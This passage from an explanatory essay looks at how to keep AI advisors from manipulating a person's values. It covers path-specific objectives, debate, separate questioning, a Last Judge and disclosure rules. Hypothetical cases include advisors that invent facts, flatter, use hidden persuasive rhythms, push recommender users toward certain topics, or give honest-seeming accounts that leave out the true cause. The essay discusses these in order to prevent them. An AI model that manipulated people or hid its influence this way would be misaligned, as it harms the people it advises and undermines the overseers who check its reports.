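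They also mention combining debate with handing over judgment. Two AIs would debate which of two people Fred should trust to decide next, and each would have to support its case with factual predictions that he could check by questioning the AI. This would be easier for him than judging a theory of animal ethics.

Sometimes it is better to question the advisors separately. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a result in computer science implies that a weak questioner can check more claims by questioning two cooperating witnesses who can't communicate than by listening to two who compete. Neither witness knows what the other has been asked, so they struggle to keep a false story consistent, which is why police question suspects in separate rooms. Separate questioning should therefore help to catch advisors that invent facts about a cow's nervous system. But it wouldn't help if both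 advisors sincerely believe that cows hardly matter, because neither would be lying.

### Removing the reason to influence

Another approach is to make sure that the AI has nothing to gain by changing what Fred values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses this with diagrams of cause and effect. In Fred's case, one arrow would run from the AI's advice to his values, and another from his values to the AI's score, because he gives the score. A separate route would run from the advice to the score through everything else the advice does, such as helping him buy a better dinner. The AI may have an incentive to control his values because a route from its advice to its score passes through them. The informal test for such an incentive in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is whether it would matter to the AI if it could set his values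 separately from everything else it affects.

Farquhar and colleagues remove the effect of the advice on the person's values, but only when calculating the AI's score. They work out what the person's values would have been if the AI had taken some default action, and score the AI as if the person had those values. Suppose the AI plans to close the slaughterhouses, and Fred will give the plan a score equal to his concern for cows. Normally the AI gains 70 points by first persuading him to raise his concern from 20 to 90. If his concern would have been 20 under the default action, the calculation uses that number, and the AI scores 20 whatever it says to him.

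One example of the method is a machine whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary machine pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A second machine, scored as if the person were still on the path, takes the long way round and gets 1 point for melted ice cream. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second machine takes the short path. So it responds to the path being clear without having a reason to clear it.

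This method removes the advisor's motive to change a person's values, but the advisor may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the values be stable, meaning that actions not meant to change them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also tested a case without this stability, a simulation in which programs recommend articles and score a point for every click. Simulated users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the change in their tastes but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed users the same topics more often.

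Fred's values may be no more stable than these users' tastes. An advisor could choose a book about cattle because it explains digestion well, and the photographs could still move Fred from 20 to 50. The method also gives little protection against an honest advisor, which can determine Fred's verdict without any motive to change him.

The builders also have to choose a default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest predicting how values would develop under a policy people trust, assuming some natural rate of change, or freezing them as they are. An extrapolation is meant to determine how Fred's values would develop in good conditions, so choosing the default already answers part of that question. If the builders freeze his values, they give the AI no credit for helping him improve them.

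Carroll and colleagues make a similar criticism in their comparison of eight possible goals for an AI that can change people. They group this method with goals that judge an AI by the values a person would have had without it, and they group Yudkowsky's proposal with goals that treat one set of values as correct. Neither kind of goal guarantees that the AI will leave a person's values alone. In an example they adapt from Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and so changes his values, although the change itself does not help the AI meet its goal.

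One of the researchers' own proposals allows the AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would find the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This would protect Derek, but it often prevents the AI from acting at all. For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories now but would love them once he believed them. These two versions of Bob disagree about whether the AI should show him any, so it can only leave him alone. The researchers conclude that each of the eight goals either allows bad influence or is too cautious. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

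Christiano and colleagues would also separate the person who judges the result from the people the AI has influenced. A Fred from one possible future would judge a different future by asking the AI factual questions about it. The AI would then gain nothing by making the people in that future easy to please. But the judging Fred may not share the values of anyone who would have to live there. And if both Freds had learned about cows from the same advisor, having one judge the other's conclusions wouldn't help much.

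### The Last Judge

A person outside the extrapolation can also check the result at the end. Yudkowsky's Last Judge may only approve it or stop it. Arbital illustrates this restriction by supposing that the ancient Greeks had built the AI. If they could look at the output and correct it, they would notice the lack of glorious deaths in battle and add some. If they refused to look, they might miss a technical fault that turned their world into paperclips. A judge who can answer only yes or no can catch the fault without being able to add the battles.

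Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that hack the mind of the judge who views it. To keep whatever the judge has seen from reaching the programmers, it suggests that the judge, a volunteer, could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge's answer is no.

The judge could also be persuaded by ordinary arguments. Yudkowsky imagines an outcome in which the AI has followed infants' own wishes and let them grow into strange minds that never become human. The Last Judge sees the weeping parents and reads the "sage justifications in moral philosophy" for what happened to their children. If the advisor educated the people who wrote those justifications, it can influence the judge through their writing. A judge who refuses to read the justifications will probably reject some good outcomes just because they look strange. If the AI writes a neutral summary instead,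 it has to decide which facts to include, which was the problem with the fact-only rule.

The AI could help by showing the judge what Fred concluded with each of several advisors, which would indicate whether the verdict depended on Fred or on the advisor. The judge would still rely on the AI to run the comparisons and report them honestly, which is the problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* addresses.

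The protection also weakens with repeated attempts. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving any given bad outcome. If the builders produce three bad outcomes, the chance that the judge approves at least one is about 14%. After twelve, it is about 46%. Arbital makes the same point about repeated attempts to define extrapolated volition. The attempt that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

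Arbital also describes a check that doesn't require a person to inspect the result. The AI would extrapolate everybody on Earth, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and let the extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on the first result. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate everybody again, leaving out the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others, and the contributors would vote once more. If they voted no again, the AI would shut down safely. This check is meant for the case in which most of humanity turns out to be selfish, and it might work there. But it is weak protection against capture by the advisor, because the same advisor could have educated both the voters and the people whose result they are voting on.

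### Telling people about the influence

Existing AI systems advise people but don't extrapolate what their idealized selves would conclude, and developers have begun to write rules for that advice. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It also tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency to influence them.

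An advisor could apply this test to its plans for Fred. If it plans to flatter him until he agrees, it will probably avoid telling him, since flattery works less well when he knows about the plan. If it plans to show him that he has miscounted the cattle, it can tell him so beforehand and the correction will work just as well. So the test can distinguish some tricks from some reasons without a general definition of manipulation.

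But the test depends on the advisor's comfort, and an advisor with the wrong values may be perfectly comfortable. If it sincerely puts cows at 10 and thinks Fred is sentimental, it can believe it is helping him get over his sentimentality and readily tell him so. Builders could be stricter and make the advisor actually tell Fred its own view of cows, how many arguments it considered and why it chose the one he is hearing. Most people would be on their guard if an advisor told them it had looked at a thousand arguments and chosen the one they would find hardest to resist.

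Fred may be swayed even if he is on his guard. In the trolley experiments, people followed ChatGPT's advice even when they knew where it came from, and the judge in the economists' courtroom was swayed despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor's test worked. Disclosures also take time and attention to read. If Fred had to read the history of every sentence, he might stop reading and trust the advisor.

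Fred might not understand the disclosure either. The honesty that Christiano and colleagues hope to get from an AI covers only causes a person could follow. For any other cause, they would accept "randomness", or something beyond human understanding, as the explanation. An advisor could find that a certain rhythm in its sentences makes Fred slightly fonder of animals, for reasons no human psychologist has discovered. If Fred asked why he had changed his mind, the advisor's answer could meet that standard of honesty without mentioning the rhythm.
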